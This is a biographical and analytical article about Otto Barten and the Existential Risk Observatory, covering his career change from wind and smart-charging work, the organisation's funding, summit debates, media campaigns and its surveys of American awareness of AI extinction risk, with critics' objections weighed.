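# Otto Barten: from sustainable energy engineering to the Existential Risk Observatory

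## From physics and wind energy to existential risk

Otto Barten is a Dutch campaigner and the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit in Amsterdam that tries to make human extinction less likely by informing public debate. He trained in physics and sustainable energy, then worked on wind turbines and electric car charging. He started the Observatory in 2021 after coming to believe that advanced AI threatens human survival more than climate change does.

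An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, such as through a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many early funders of existential risk work belong to it, and a local group of effective altruists played some part in Barten's change of direction.

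### Wind turbines, car chargers and Extinction Rebellion

Barten has a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Groningen and a master's in sustainable energy technology from Delft University of Technology, according to the notes to a London Futurists podcast episode, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). The notes also list work as a sustainable energy engineer, data scientist and entrepreneur, and in the interview Barten mentions building wind turbines. The Existential Risk Observatory said in an introduction to effective altruists, soon after its founding, that Barten had also worked as a consultant and had founded and sold a smart charging company. Barten says the start-up came after the wind turbines and was under way in 2020. These sources do not identify any employer, the start-up or its buyer, or give dates for Barten's work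 as a consultant or data scientist.

Most drivers plug in their electric cars when they get home in the early evening, already one of the peaks in electricity demand, according to *Smart charging*, a Utrecht University piece on the energy scientist Nico Brinkel's 2025 dissertation. But a car parked from six in the evening until eight the next morning may need only a few of those hours to charge. Smart charging software can delay charging until the grid has room or power is plentiful. Barten's company wanted to match charging to the hours with the most sun and wind.

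Outside work, Barten was an activist with Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement known for road blockades and other civil disobedience, and with a Dutch organisation that Barten does not name. Many people in those circles feared that climate change would end humanity. Barten shared some of that fear, but later came to worry mostly about a different cause of extinction.

In the 2025 interview, one of the podcast's hosts asked whether disruptive protest drives the public away. The transcript is machine-generated and unreliable on this point. In it, Barten denies any serious risk of backlash and then, in the same sentence, says that backlash happened in the Netherlands. He probably said "I do think" where the transcript has "I don't think", since the rest of his answer assumes that backlash occurs. Barten suggests that Extinction Rebellion's actions may be one reason why some Dutch people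 moved towards the populist right, though he offers no evidence for the link. He holds the people who react that way responsible, not the protesters. He thinks activists say what they believe and act on it, and that it is too much to ask them to model every effect on society as well.

The host objected that a backlash damages policy whoever is to blame for it. Barten conceded much of this. He said a group that could reliably foresee a backlash might do better to choose another strategy, but that such effects are hard to predict and some pressure is necessary to get anything moving. That concession is more useful to a campaigner than the moral point about blame, because votes cast in a backlash count even if Barten is right about who caused it.

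### A lecture and a ten-year plan

The change began with a lecture by Anders Sandberg, a futurist at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied existential risk. (In the podcast transcript, the speaker is named Andrew and the institute is in London.) Looking back, Barten found it absurd never to have thought about humanity's future before, and recalled being unable to estimate, even to within a factor of ten, how many years our species might have left.

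By the end of 2019, Barten had formed firm views on AGI risk. He set them out on 30 December in *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length. He credited Sandberg's lecture, online reading and conversations with the local effective altruism group. He wrote that AGI was a realistic possibility, "say between 2030 and 2050", and that it could quickly become orders of magnitude smarter than humans. In his view, an unaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals did not match human ones, could well cause extinction. Even an aligned one might do so if somebody gave it a faulty goal or removed its safeguards.

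Barten told the podcast that in 2020, the smart charging his start-up was working on looked about ten years away from working at scale, and it did not seem that unlikely that AGI would exist by then. The work seemed pointless because AGI could do it in a trivial amount of time if things went well, and nobody would be left to drive the cars if things went badly.

These two accounts fit together, though the ten-year calculation assumes that AGI arrives early. Ten years from 2020 is 2030, the very start of the window Barten had just given for AGI. The 2019 post already rates extinction from AGI as much more likely than extinction from climate change, so the calculation seems to have been the final push rather than the origin of the idea.

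The Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer published a different account in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), a critical article on the existential risk movement by Colin van Heezik (2023). The article introduces Barten as a student who had announced a Dutch "x-risk club" on an effective altruist platform. According to the article, Barten reported being influenced by the lectures of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute.

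"Student" is almost certainly a mistake. Barten was 33 at the end of 2019 and already running a company, and the OECD, whose AI policy blog published an article by Barten in January 2023, lists the same three occupations as the podcast. These biographies probably all go back to Barten, but they are consistent. Van Heezik's claim about Bostrom is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom and Sandberg were colleagues, "online reading" could easily include Bostrom's lectures, and Barten discusses one of Bostrom's papers with some familiarity in the podcast. But Barten named Sandberg in 2019 and again in 2025, which is better evidence than van Heezik's claim. Van Heezik quotes nothing from Barten, makes the claim in one sentence that also covers Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest group PauseAI, and elsewhere calls the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn a Finn.

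### The argument for leaving climate work

Barten has never set out a formal argument for switching from climate work to AI risk, but its premises appear in the posts and the interview. The argument assumes that extinction matters more than almost anything else, that AI is much more likely than climate change to cause it, that AGI is near enough to take priority over climate work, and that someone from outside the field can help.

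Barten says little about why extinction matters. In Barten's view, anyone who learns that humanity might end, or might lose all its future value, should see that this obviously outranks other problems. *Climate change and longtermism new book length report*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the fuller reasoning. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter enormously, care most about permanent harms, and after an extinction there are no future generations at all. By contrast, the report projects that sea level will rise about 75 centimetres this century on current policy and 10 metres over 10,000 years, which would change every coastline on Earth but leave people alive to adapt.

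In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines it by the loss of very large quantities of future value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. Roughly, these are that the total amount of well-being is what counts, that humanity should use technology to outgrow its present limits, and that the far future carries most of the moral weight. They say most people do not hold these values, so it is undemocratic to use them to set priorities for all of humanity.

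Barten has no direct answer to this but may not need one. A one-in-ten chance of an extinction that kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future people. That would matter on nearly all ethical views, so the argument depends on whether the one-in-ten estimate is right.

That number comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, whose book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI, a hundredfold difference. This matters for choosing a career, because work that removed one hundredth of the AI risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, as much as eliminating the whole existential risk from climate change.

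But these estimates are one person's judgements, as there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Barten calls them "probably realistic" in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* but does not derive them independently. The book cannot have prompted Barten's change of mind, because it appeared after the 2019 post. In the discussion under *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*, Barten was already convinced of the risk but still asking whether anyone knew a reliable overview of AGI risks, ideally an equivalent of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

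Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft, Barten's old university, tells van Heezik that there is no scientific evidence for extinction by AI. A remark Barten made in a November 2020 LessWrong discussion, *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety*, is a partial reply. He suggested that any existential risk above a threshold of, say, 1% may be too high, in which case it hardly matters whether the true figure is 10% or 15%. Ord's estimate for AI could then be several times too large and still call for action, while his estimate for climate change is a tenth of the threshold. This argument works against a critic who thinks the risk is 3%, but not against Dobbe, who sees no basis for any number.

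Dobbe also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and that technology companies like such talk because it helps them avoid regulation. The point about regulation hardly applies to Barten, who already wanted society to be ready to stop AGI development altogether in the 2019 post, a position the industry hardly shares. Dobbe does not believe that designers can build safety into an AI system, any more than into an atom bomb or a hammer, because safety depends on how people use it. Barten also distrusts purely technical fixes, but for other reasons. The complaint about distraction has more force, and Barten's own career is a small example of it, since Barten left engineering work on climate change, which was plainly happening, for a problem that might arise. Barten still ranks climate change second among the world's problems, mostly for reasons unrelated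 to extinction.

The claim about timing is the weakest of the four. One person who replied to Barten's 2019 post was moving the opposite way, from AI to climate change. This person expected AGI to arrive slowly, because its political consequences would hold it back and because it would need experiments with new kinds of hardware. Barten suspected that progress could be faster. If AI took over the tasks of the researchers who improve chips and algorithms, it could start to speed up its own development before anyone had built a fully general system.

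Even on Barten's dates, the two outcomes are not the only ones possible. The same commenter pointed out that a harmless AGI might arrive too late to prevent warming but still help people adapt to it. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, another post from the same circles, agrees with Barten on priorities because AGI seems to be coming faster, but it also asks what happens if AGI is late. Utrecht University's *Even smarter charging of electric cars* reports that public charging stations in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Utrecht have used smart charging on a large scale in recent years. That the technology spread without waiting for AGI counts against calling the work pointless, although it also spread without Barten, which supports leaving it to others.

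Barten acknowledged in 2019 that moving from energy engineering to AI carried a large penalty in knowledge, credibility and contacts, but thought AI's greater importance made it worthwhile. The work Barten had in mind was to read up on the state of AI, take the main conclusions from academics and present them well to policymakers and the public, which needed no very special qualifications. By November 2020 Barten was treating the engineering years as an asset. Barten wrote that engineers who are close to a topic become worse judges of its risks. Much of engineering, Barten added, is trial and error, in which people try an idea, "it says boom", and they try something else, but with AGI there might be no second attempt.

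Barten also argued that because hardly anyone was working on the politics of delay, an hour spent on it would probably do more good than an hour of technical safety research, except for people with a real talent for the research. One commenter objected that this didn't show that people who can't do the technical work would be good at changing policy or public opinion, and warned that raising awareness could backfire by making governments keener to get AGI first. When someone proposed strict rules for AGI research instead of a full stop, Barten called it a useful path to explore. Barten also asked for the names of others who held the same view as Barten, because "frankly it feels lonely".

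In October 2020, Barten asked LessWrong readers for help with an application to Sandberg's institute, FHI. *Help wanted feedback on research proposals for FHI* listed three possible topics: the arguments for and against postponing superintelligence, the reasons people doubt that it will come, and what the workings of democracy could teach those trying to align AGI. It is not documented whether he submitted the application or what the outcome was. In a later forum comment signed Otto, the writer says only that they quit working on the energy transition to found the Observatory.

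## Founding and running the Existential Risk Observatory

Barten founded the Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021. On 12 August, under the forum name Otto, Barten presented it to effective altruists in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (2021). Researchers in the field put their research first, which Barten found understandable, but this left hardly anyone explaining existential risk to the general public. Barten knew of no other organisation focused on this.

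### The plan and its first target

The Existential Risk Observatory expected wider awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes to the problem. It also expected people who already knew about existential risk to give it higher priority, and a more diverse field to respond more robustly. The plan does not explain how a newspaper article would lead to, say, a new research institute. Somebody with a budget has to read the article, believe it and fund the work, and most readers will not do all three. That matters less if a few influential readers are enough, and by 2022 the Observatory had adopted roughly that view.

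The Observatory began its work in the Netherlands because Barten's contacts were there. It preferred newspapers to social media because a newspaper lends a message credibility and leaves room for nuance, while a social media post may have to exaggerate to get noticed. Its first target was for major Dutch news outlets to publish at least 25% more articles mentioning existential risk in a relevant context by the end of March 2022.

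The Existential Risk Observatory met the target by its own count. It reported in 2022 that Dutch national print media had run seven articles on existential risk and AI the year before without its help. It had added two opinion pieces, one in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper Het Parool. To get them published, it found academic allies, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, and wrote to journalists who might be interested.

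Two articles on top of seven is an increase of 29%. One would have been 14%, so the Observatory needed a second op-ed to meet its target. Because it counted its own articles, it could succeed without prompting any journalist to write about the subject. Getting into two national newspapers within a year is a good result for an unknown organisation, but two op-eds don't support the Observatory's conclusion that it had proven a small group could influence a national debate. A later update that year had somewhat better evidence. A leading columnist had written about existential risk from AI, and another journalist was planning a major article.

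### Panic and dangerous information

Some people in the field feared that public warnings would cause panic, depression or passivity, politicise the subject, or crowd out other important topics. The Observatory replied that books, The Guardian, The Economist and The New Yorker had already covered existential risk, and that it had looked through the reactions on social media without finding these effects to any significant extent. Those reactions are reasonable evidence about panic, which people would probably show in their comments, but poor evidence about crowding out, because they don't show which articles on other topics editors chose not to commission. Reactions to a handful of articles also can't show what much heavier coverage would do.

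An information hazard is true information that can do harm when it spreads, such as a method for making a virus deadlier. To avoid spreading such information, the Observatory asked existing institutes for feedback, modelled its content and style on their publications, and promised to leave out technical details and point only to weaknesses that somebody should fix. These rules suit biology better than AI, because if awareness itself leads governments to race to build AGI, as a LessWrong commenter had warned Barten, leaving out technical details doesn't help.

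A commenter on the 2022 results said effective altruists had a more ordinary reason to avoid the press, because they expected journalists to misunderstand them or fit their words into a ready-made story. The commenter thought op-eds avoided most of this but wondered whether "existential risk" might become a buzzword attached to unrelated proposals. The Observatory replied that it had seen a few dozen mainstream articles by others, and more than 90% had no such problems.

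### Board, staff and partners

Barten was president of the first board and ran the organisation day to day. Joep Sauren, an entrepreneur experienced in running organisations, was treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a leading Dutch publishing house, was secretary. Ben Bucknall, a researcher with a background in pure mathematics, checked that the Observatory's information was reliable and up to date. The other researcher, Craig Laurie Quarg, was a social worker and social theorist. Pierre Vandenberghe did the marketing. Francesca Fleurbaay organised an online conference in October 2021 with academics, the head of a climate group and a campaigner against nuclear weapons.

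None of the seven had a background in AI research, according to the biographies in the plan. This fits Barten's view in 2019 that the work did not require one. In 2022 the Observatory told people who wanted to start similar organizations in other countries that they needed strong motivation and preferably some management experience, but not necessarily an academic background in the subject.

Sources differ on whether Barten founded the Observatory alone. The plan gives only Barten the title of founder, as does Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list of people who signed an appeal for international limits on AI. But the notes to *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* use the word "co-founding", and the Observatory referred to "the founders" in 2022. Some sources probably also count Sauren and van der Wal, who were on the board within months of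 the founding, as founders. Van Heezik calls Jaan Tallinn both a co-founder and a funder. This is probably a mistake, since the plan doesn't mention Tallinn and describes the Observatory as self-funded.

Barten also sits on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, which lists Barten on the global board. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists Barten as secretary of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind the movement, with Meindertsma as chairman and Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer. Board members are unpaid.

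PauseAI recruits volunteers and stages protests, some of them outside the offices of AI companies, while the Observatory keeps to articles, events, research and policy advice. Barten, who had been an activist with Extinction Rebellion, is involved in both kinds of campaign. His seat on PauseAI's board makes it harder to believe that the Observatory is the neutral monitor its name suggests.

The Observatory's main events partner in 2023 was Conjecture, a London company that does technical AI safety research and whose chief executive is Connor Leahy. More recent partners are the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, and the research group MIT FutureTech. Both are working with the Observatory on an overview of threat models, according to the Observatory's page for *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, an evening Barten hosted for 119 people.

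### Funding

The founders paid for the Observatory at first, and in 2022 it called its dependence on their money and work a key risk. Outside money arrived that year, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that distributes mostly Tallinn's money, recommended $44,000 from Tallinn for general support. The largest grant in the same round was $1,274,000, to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

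In December 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, awarded the Observatory $24,484. The money was for events where experts such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell would meet politicians and journalists, according to *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. A third funder, the European think tank International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), contributed an unknown amount.

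Barten appealed for donations in November 2024. The three funders had given only "relatively modest amounts", and the Observatory had enough money left for about five months. He put the cost of a debate at around $20,000, including the venue, travel, hotels and working hours, and that of a research paper on the proposed treaty at $18,000. The two grants of known size totalled $68,484, enough for three debates.

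The Observatory outlasted April 2025, five months from November 2024, and was still doing research in 2026, but it is unclear who has paid for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no further grant to it in any round up to 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund no longer exists. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for PauseAI Global. Together that is 34 times the Observatory's only grant from the fund. These donors are therefore willing to pay for at least some campaigns against AI development, so the Observatory's shortage of money must have another cause. The donors may prefer a movement with volunteers in many countries, or the Observatory may not have applied.

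### Debates around the AI summits

In its 2022 update, the Observatory wrote that it had come to believe most informing happens through personal contact, when the people who lead a public debate learn something and pass it on. It had held an evening of drinks for journalists, effective altruists and opinion leaders, which it said had worked very well. "Social proof is key," it wrote, meaning that people take a risk more seriously when others they respect do so.

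The British government held the first international AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three weeks earlier, on 10 October, the Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture held an evening event at Conway Hall in London on the best and worst outcomes for humanity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the British MP Robert Buckland and Leahy were to give talks, and Tallinn, a journalist, an economist and an ICFG analyst were on the panel. Over 250 people came, according to the Observatory's *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*.

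That announcement was for a second debate, on 31 October at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park. Only 150 people had invitations to the summit, and the Observatory offered 300 places to others who wanted to join the discussion. Russell was the main speaker. The panel included Tallinn, Hal Hodson of The Economist and the head of ICFG. The Observatory's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* also lists the physicist Max Tegmark. It is not known how many of the 300 places were filled.

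For the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Observatory moved its event online. Its *Announcing the AI Safety Summit Talks with Yoshua Bengio* lists Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, as the first speaker, followed by Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI scientists, and a panel with Tegmark. Bengio was again the main speaker at the Observatory's debate at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The panelists were Tallinn, Kenneth Cukier of The Economist and Emma Verhoeff of the Dutch foreign ministry, and Barten hosted. The Observatory's event page, *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, lists 48 people as going, far fewer than came to Conway Hall, though the final number may have been higher.

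Barten wrote in the 2024 appeal that these events had helped to turn the summits' narratives towards existential risk. That is doubtful for Bletchley. The Observatory wrote in its own announcement that world leaders would be discussing how to prevent human extinction, so the subject was already on the agenda. Politico had reported in September 2023, before either debate, that the existential risk movement was influencing the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The debates did give a tiny organisation access to a serving minister, but not necessarily agreement. When critics complained after Bletchley that politicians had shown too little will to regulate, Donelan answered that her government wanted the right balance between safety and innovation.

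"Debate" also fits the format only loosely. Barten described it as experts on existential risk on one side and journalists and members of parliament on the other, so the experts were addressing influential listeners more than opponents. The Observatory and Conjecture advertised the Conway Hall evening as a "briefing event", which seems more accurate. An evening with Leahy in Amsterdam, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, probably came closer to a debate, because Pakhuis de Zwijger promised a panel of Dutch politicians and experts in AI ethics and policy.

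### Present harms and Tallinn's money

Four weeks after Bletchley, van Heezik's article in De Groene Amsterdammer placed the Observatory in a network of think tanks and lobby groups that its critics say serves the technology companies. Dobbe makes the central charge, that extinction talk distracts from present harms and helps companies avoid regulation. Other critics in the article list those harms as exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and power in the hands of a few people.

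Sunak is Dobbe's best example. The prime minister quoted a public statement on the risk of extinction, promised research into AI safety, and added that Britain would not rush to regulate. Dobbe calls this "safety washing", a show of concern that leaves business free to carry on. The example shows that a politician can use extinction as a reason to study AI instead of regulating it, but not that Sunak would have regulated otherwise, since the government was also trying to attract AI companies to Britain. In his 2024 appeal, by contrast, Barten blames low public awareness for the failure of SB-1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.

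Van Heezik quotes no reply from Barten, but Meindertsma replies that there is no conflict, because people who worry about extinction also pay attention to other dangers. The evidence is a Dutch petition from June 2023 that called on politicians to take control of AI. Meindertsma, who helped start the petition, gave existential risk more prominence in the first draft, then shifted the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and human rights, still refused to sign.

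The petition supports Meindertsma's view in one way, since someone who fears extinction worked on a text mostly about present harms. But covering those harms left less room for existential risk, which is close to Dobbe's point that the two compete for attention.

Meindertsma also answers Dobbe's complaint about the lack of scientific evidence, asking how much that matters when the possible harm is so severe. Meindertsma thinks the scenarios only need to be conceivable to justify research and precaution. That is a fair defence of research, which requires little sacrifice, but a worldwide halt to AI training would require far more and needs a stronger argument.

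Van Heezik points out that Tallinn, who sponsors the Observatory, also owns part of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI by stressing safety. If Anthropic wins on safety, the attention that Tallinn's think tanks attract could be good for business. Van Heezik thinks the technology billionaires are mostly competing with one another and does not allege a conspiracy.

Van Heezik's argument doesn't depend on Tallinn's $44,000 buying favours for Anthropic, because public worry about AI may help the company with the most careful reputation, whatever the people spreading the worry ask for. The money would also be a strange way to buy favours, since Barten wants governments to be able to stop training at every company, including Anthropic. The Observatory told its Paris audience that Tallinn invests in Anthropic and DeepMind, but it also gave him a seat on at least three of its four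 summit panels. ICFG, another funder, had a seat on both panels in 2023.

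## Raising public awareness and measuring it

Barten argues for public campaigning on the grounds that politicians cannot sell AI rules to voters who see no danger. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" Barten asked in the November 2024 appeal for donations. In a LessWrong comment, otto.barten applied the same reasoning to evals, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. Barten thought regulation depends on awareness and political support rather than on the quality of these tests, so the money for evals should have gone to awareness and lobbying.

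Barten thinks researchers and policymakers also need to be informed, and that everyone needs to hear about the right threat model, meaning a worked-out account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If awareness rose far enough, he would be mostly optimistic that states could agree on a global AI safety treaty and enforce it. The Observatory has a good deal of data on whether articles raise awareness, but much less on whether awareness leads to rules.

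### From Dutch newspapers to TIME

The Existential Risk Observatory preferred newspapers to social media from the start. For 2022, it aimed to publish at least three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American media. The American magazine TIME ran an essay by Barten and Yampolskiy in March 2023. By November 2024, the Observatory had published four pieces in TIME and around 20 other media items within two years, and by May 2025 its total was about 40. It has also published in the Dutch daily NRC and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Barten told donors that $35,000 would cover roughly two pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones.

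Barten previously argued for newspapers alone, but in a 2025 forum discussion of social media work on AI risk, he recommended dividing money between the most effective social media projects, the most effective traditional media projects and direct lobbying, to avoid relying on one method.

### Counting the people who name AI

The Observatory has surveyed public awareness since December 2022. It asks people to "list three events, in order of probability (from most to least probable)", that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Because the question does not mention AI, it identifies people who make the connection unprompted. The Observatory recruits the participants, about 300 American adults fluent in English, through Prolific, an online service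 that pays people to take part in research.

*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2025) reports that about 7% of participants named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.) A follow-up in 2026 reported 34%. Barten calls the method rough and says that some participants don't take every question seriously. Barten does not think the 24% or 34% figure means much by itself, and puts more weight on the direction of change.

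In a survey of 300 people, a result of 34% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be due to chance, but the rises from 15% to 24% and from 24% to 34% are unlikely to be, so awareness has almost certainly risen among the sort of people who answer surveys on Prolific.

Those people are not typical Americans. A commenter on the Observatory's first media study warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Their political lean matters more now than in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. By YouGov's figures, concern would rise 14 points in a sample with three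 liberals for every conservative, and 9 points in an evenly split one. The Observatory's surveys use a different question, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the surveys exaggerate the national rise.

The split is also bad news for campaigners, because it suggests that existential risk is becoming partisan, as some people in the field had feared. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, but by 2026 they were 17 points apart.

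Barten suspects that the rise to 34% came from faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with a lot of press attention, and suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing about as fast as it did after the release of ChatGPT. The survey results are compatible with that comparison. Awareness rose by a little over one percentage point a month between December 2022 and April 2023, by less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by at least one point a month in 2026. But each of these rates is based on only two small surveys.

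Apparently by 19 September 2026, otto.barten had published another post, "55% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk". The title doesn't give the sample size or the question, so the figure can't yet be added to the same series. If the survey was like the others, awareness rose 21 points within a few months at most, more than in the three years to December 2025. Warnings from industry figures may have triggered such a rise. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after those warnings, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The rise could be real, but a change in the question would explain it just as well.

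### What the question leaves out

Commenters on the 24% post raised two objections. First, the survey would wrongly count as unaware anyone who knows that some people fear extinction by AI but thinks other causes are more likely. Second, participants who put AI in their top three may have very different beliefs about how likely extinction is, and even someone who thinks humanity is practically safe could put AI first.

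Barten accepted both points but doubted that either made much difference. Barten replied that most people find human extinction almost absurd and that hardly anyone has three other serious candidates in mind that would push AI off the list. The Observatory had also asked for probabilities, but many people would just give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see the risk from AI at all.

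The Observatory's data support Barten on probabilities. In the December 2022 study, participants put the chance of extinction by AI within a century at 13.5% on average before seeing any article or video. At the time, only about 7% of Americans named AI unprompted. Barten's reply to the other objection is weaker. If most people find extinction almost absurd, many of those who name AI also find extinction by AI almost absurd and are unlikely to vote on it.

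In another discussion, someone assumed that films such as *The Terminator* had already made most people aware of the danger from AI. Barten answered that when people list causes of extinction, they typically write climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. So they either think a robot takeover is unlikely or expect it more than 100 years from now. These two groups need different arguments, but the survey cannot distinguish between them.

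Polls that mention AI get much higher figures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll by Quinnipiac University, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Many people evidently agree that there is a danger when a pollster brings it up but do not think of it themselves. The unprompted figure is more useful for Barten's purposes because nobody prompts voters before they vote.

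Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, ran the closest independent check. It asked 1,452 people in Britain a similar open question and compared the answers with the Observatory's results of 7% for the United States and 11% for the Netherlands. Barten thought the British results were similar to the Observatory's and took this as a reason for confidence in both. The similarity is a reason to trust the method, since the British sample was almost five times as large, but a single British survey cannot confirm the later rise in America.

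### How many readers an article converts

The Observatory measures the effect of articles and videos with a conversion rate, the share of an item's audience who newly connect AI with human extinction. About 50 people answer the open question, read or watch the item, and answer the question again. The original scoring also included people who had already named AI and then moved it higher on their list. Few had named it beforehand, so this inflates the rate only slightly.

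Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory tested ten items on 500 Americans and Dutch people in December 2022. The rate ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%, according to *Paper Summary* (2023). Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. That difference weakens the case for a strategy built on newspapers, although participants trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

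A second round in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans. *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) reports rates from around 30% for an article and a video from Fox News to 52% for an article in The Economist. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, against about 58% for Fox News, which fits the Observatory's preference for reputable outlets. But each item had only 50 participants, so the lowest and highest rates represent about 15 and 26 people. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker, so trust may not explain the difference.

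Two of the seven items appeared in TIME, which allows a partial test of whether the outlet's reputation explains the results. One was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and the other was the essay by Barten and Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's piece raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points. Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4, among the smallest increases in the study, though both pieces raised concern by 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The magazine's reputation cannot explain the gap between the two, so a piece's content probably matters at least as much as its outlet.

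Barten told donors in 2024 that the Observatory's articles converted between 34% and 50% of their readers and that about half of the effect lasted. The December 2022 study did not measure how long the effect lasted, and its figure of one half came from earlier research. None of these tests had a control group, and people who have just read an article about extinction by AI can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

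In 2025 Barten estimated around 1.8 million conversions, using an average lasting conversion rate of 22%, which implies an audience of roughly 8 million readers. He conceded that this audience figure is probably too high, because it comes mostly from circulation figures, which show how many people could have seen an article. If only half of them did, the estimate falls to 900,000 conversions.

The conversion rate is a bigger problem. It comes from people whom the Observatory paid to read an article, but Barten's calculation assumes that ordinary readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. LessWrong lists a reading time of seven minutes for a July 2023 TIME essay that otto.barten reposted there, so someone who stops after 123 seconds reads less than a third of it. The April 2023 study found that longer articles tended to convert more people, which suggests that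 how much people read matters. A lasting rate of 22% is therefore probably too high for casual readers, and the true total could be well below a million.

Barten also calculated that the Observatory had bought 254 minutes of readers' attention per dollar. With 8 million readers, that implies total spending of between $30,000 and $66,000. At the price Barten had quoted to donors, 40 items would cost about $100,000, so the estimate of 254 minutes per dollar also looks generous.

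Even 1.8 million conversions would explain little of the national trend. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so the rise from 7% to 24% represents about 44 million people. The Observatory would account for about 4% of them if every converted reader were American, and many were not. A 4% share would still be an extraordinary result for an organisation this small. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious outside cause of the earlier rise, since at least 80% of participants in each April 2023 survey had heard of it.

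Barten wants funders to use this method to choose which awareness projects to pay for, asking each for its audience size and conversion rate and backing the most effective. Barten wrote that such a fund could absorb millions. This would be better than counting clicks, but it would also reward projects that change people's survey answers five minutes later, even if the change doesn't last. The fund would therefore need a follow-up survey after some months, as well as a realistic count of readers.

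### From naming a risk to demanding rules

In a comment on Rethink Priorities' British survey, Barten wondered whether awareness of existential risk from AI would reach a tipping point, which research on other subjects places between 10% and 25%. In the Observatory's series, awareness passed 10% in April 2023 and was 24% in December 2025, when Barten was still writing about the tipping point as something to reach. At 34%, awareness would be above that range, so the tipping point should already have occurred.

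The best-known thresholds of this size come from research on committed minorities, people who stick to a new convention whatever others do and keep pressing others to adopt it. People can write "AI" third on a list in a paid survey without that commitment. The share who would join a protest or change their vote over extinction by AI is surely far below 34%, and the Observatory's question does not measure it.

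One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the 24% post, arguing that if a quarter of the public names AI among its top three causes of extinction, the work of raising awareness is nearly done and Barten should recognise a victory. In the copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barten wrote "We're not there yet", because majority support for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

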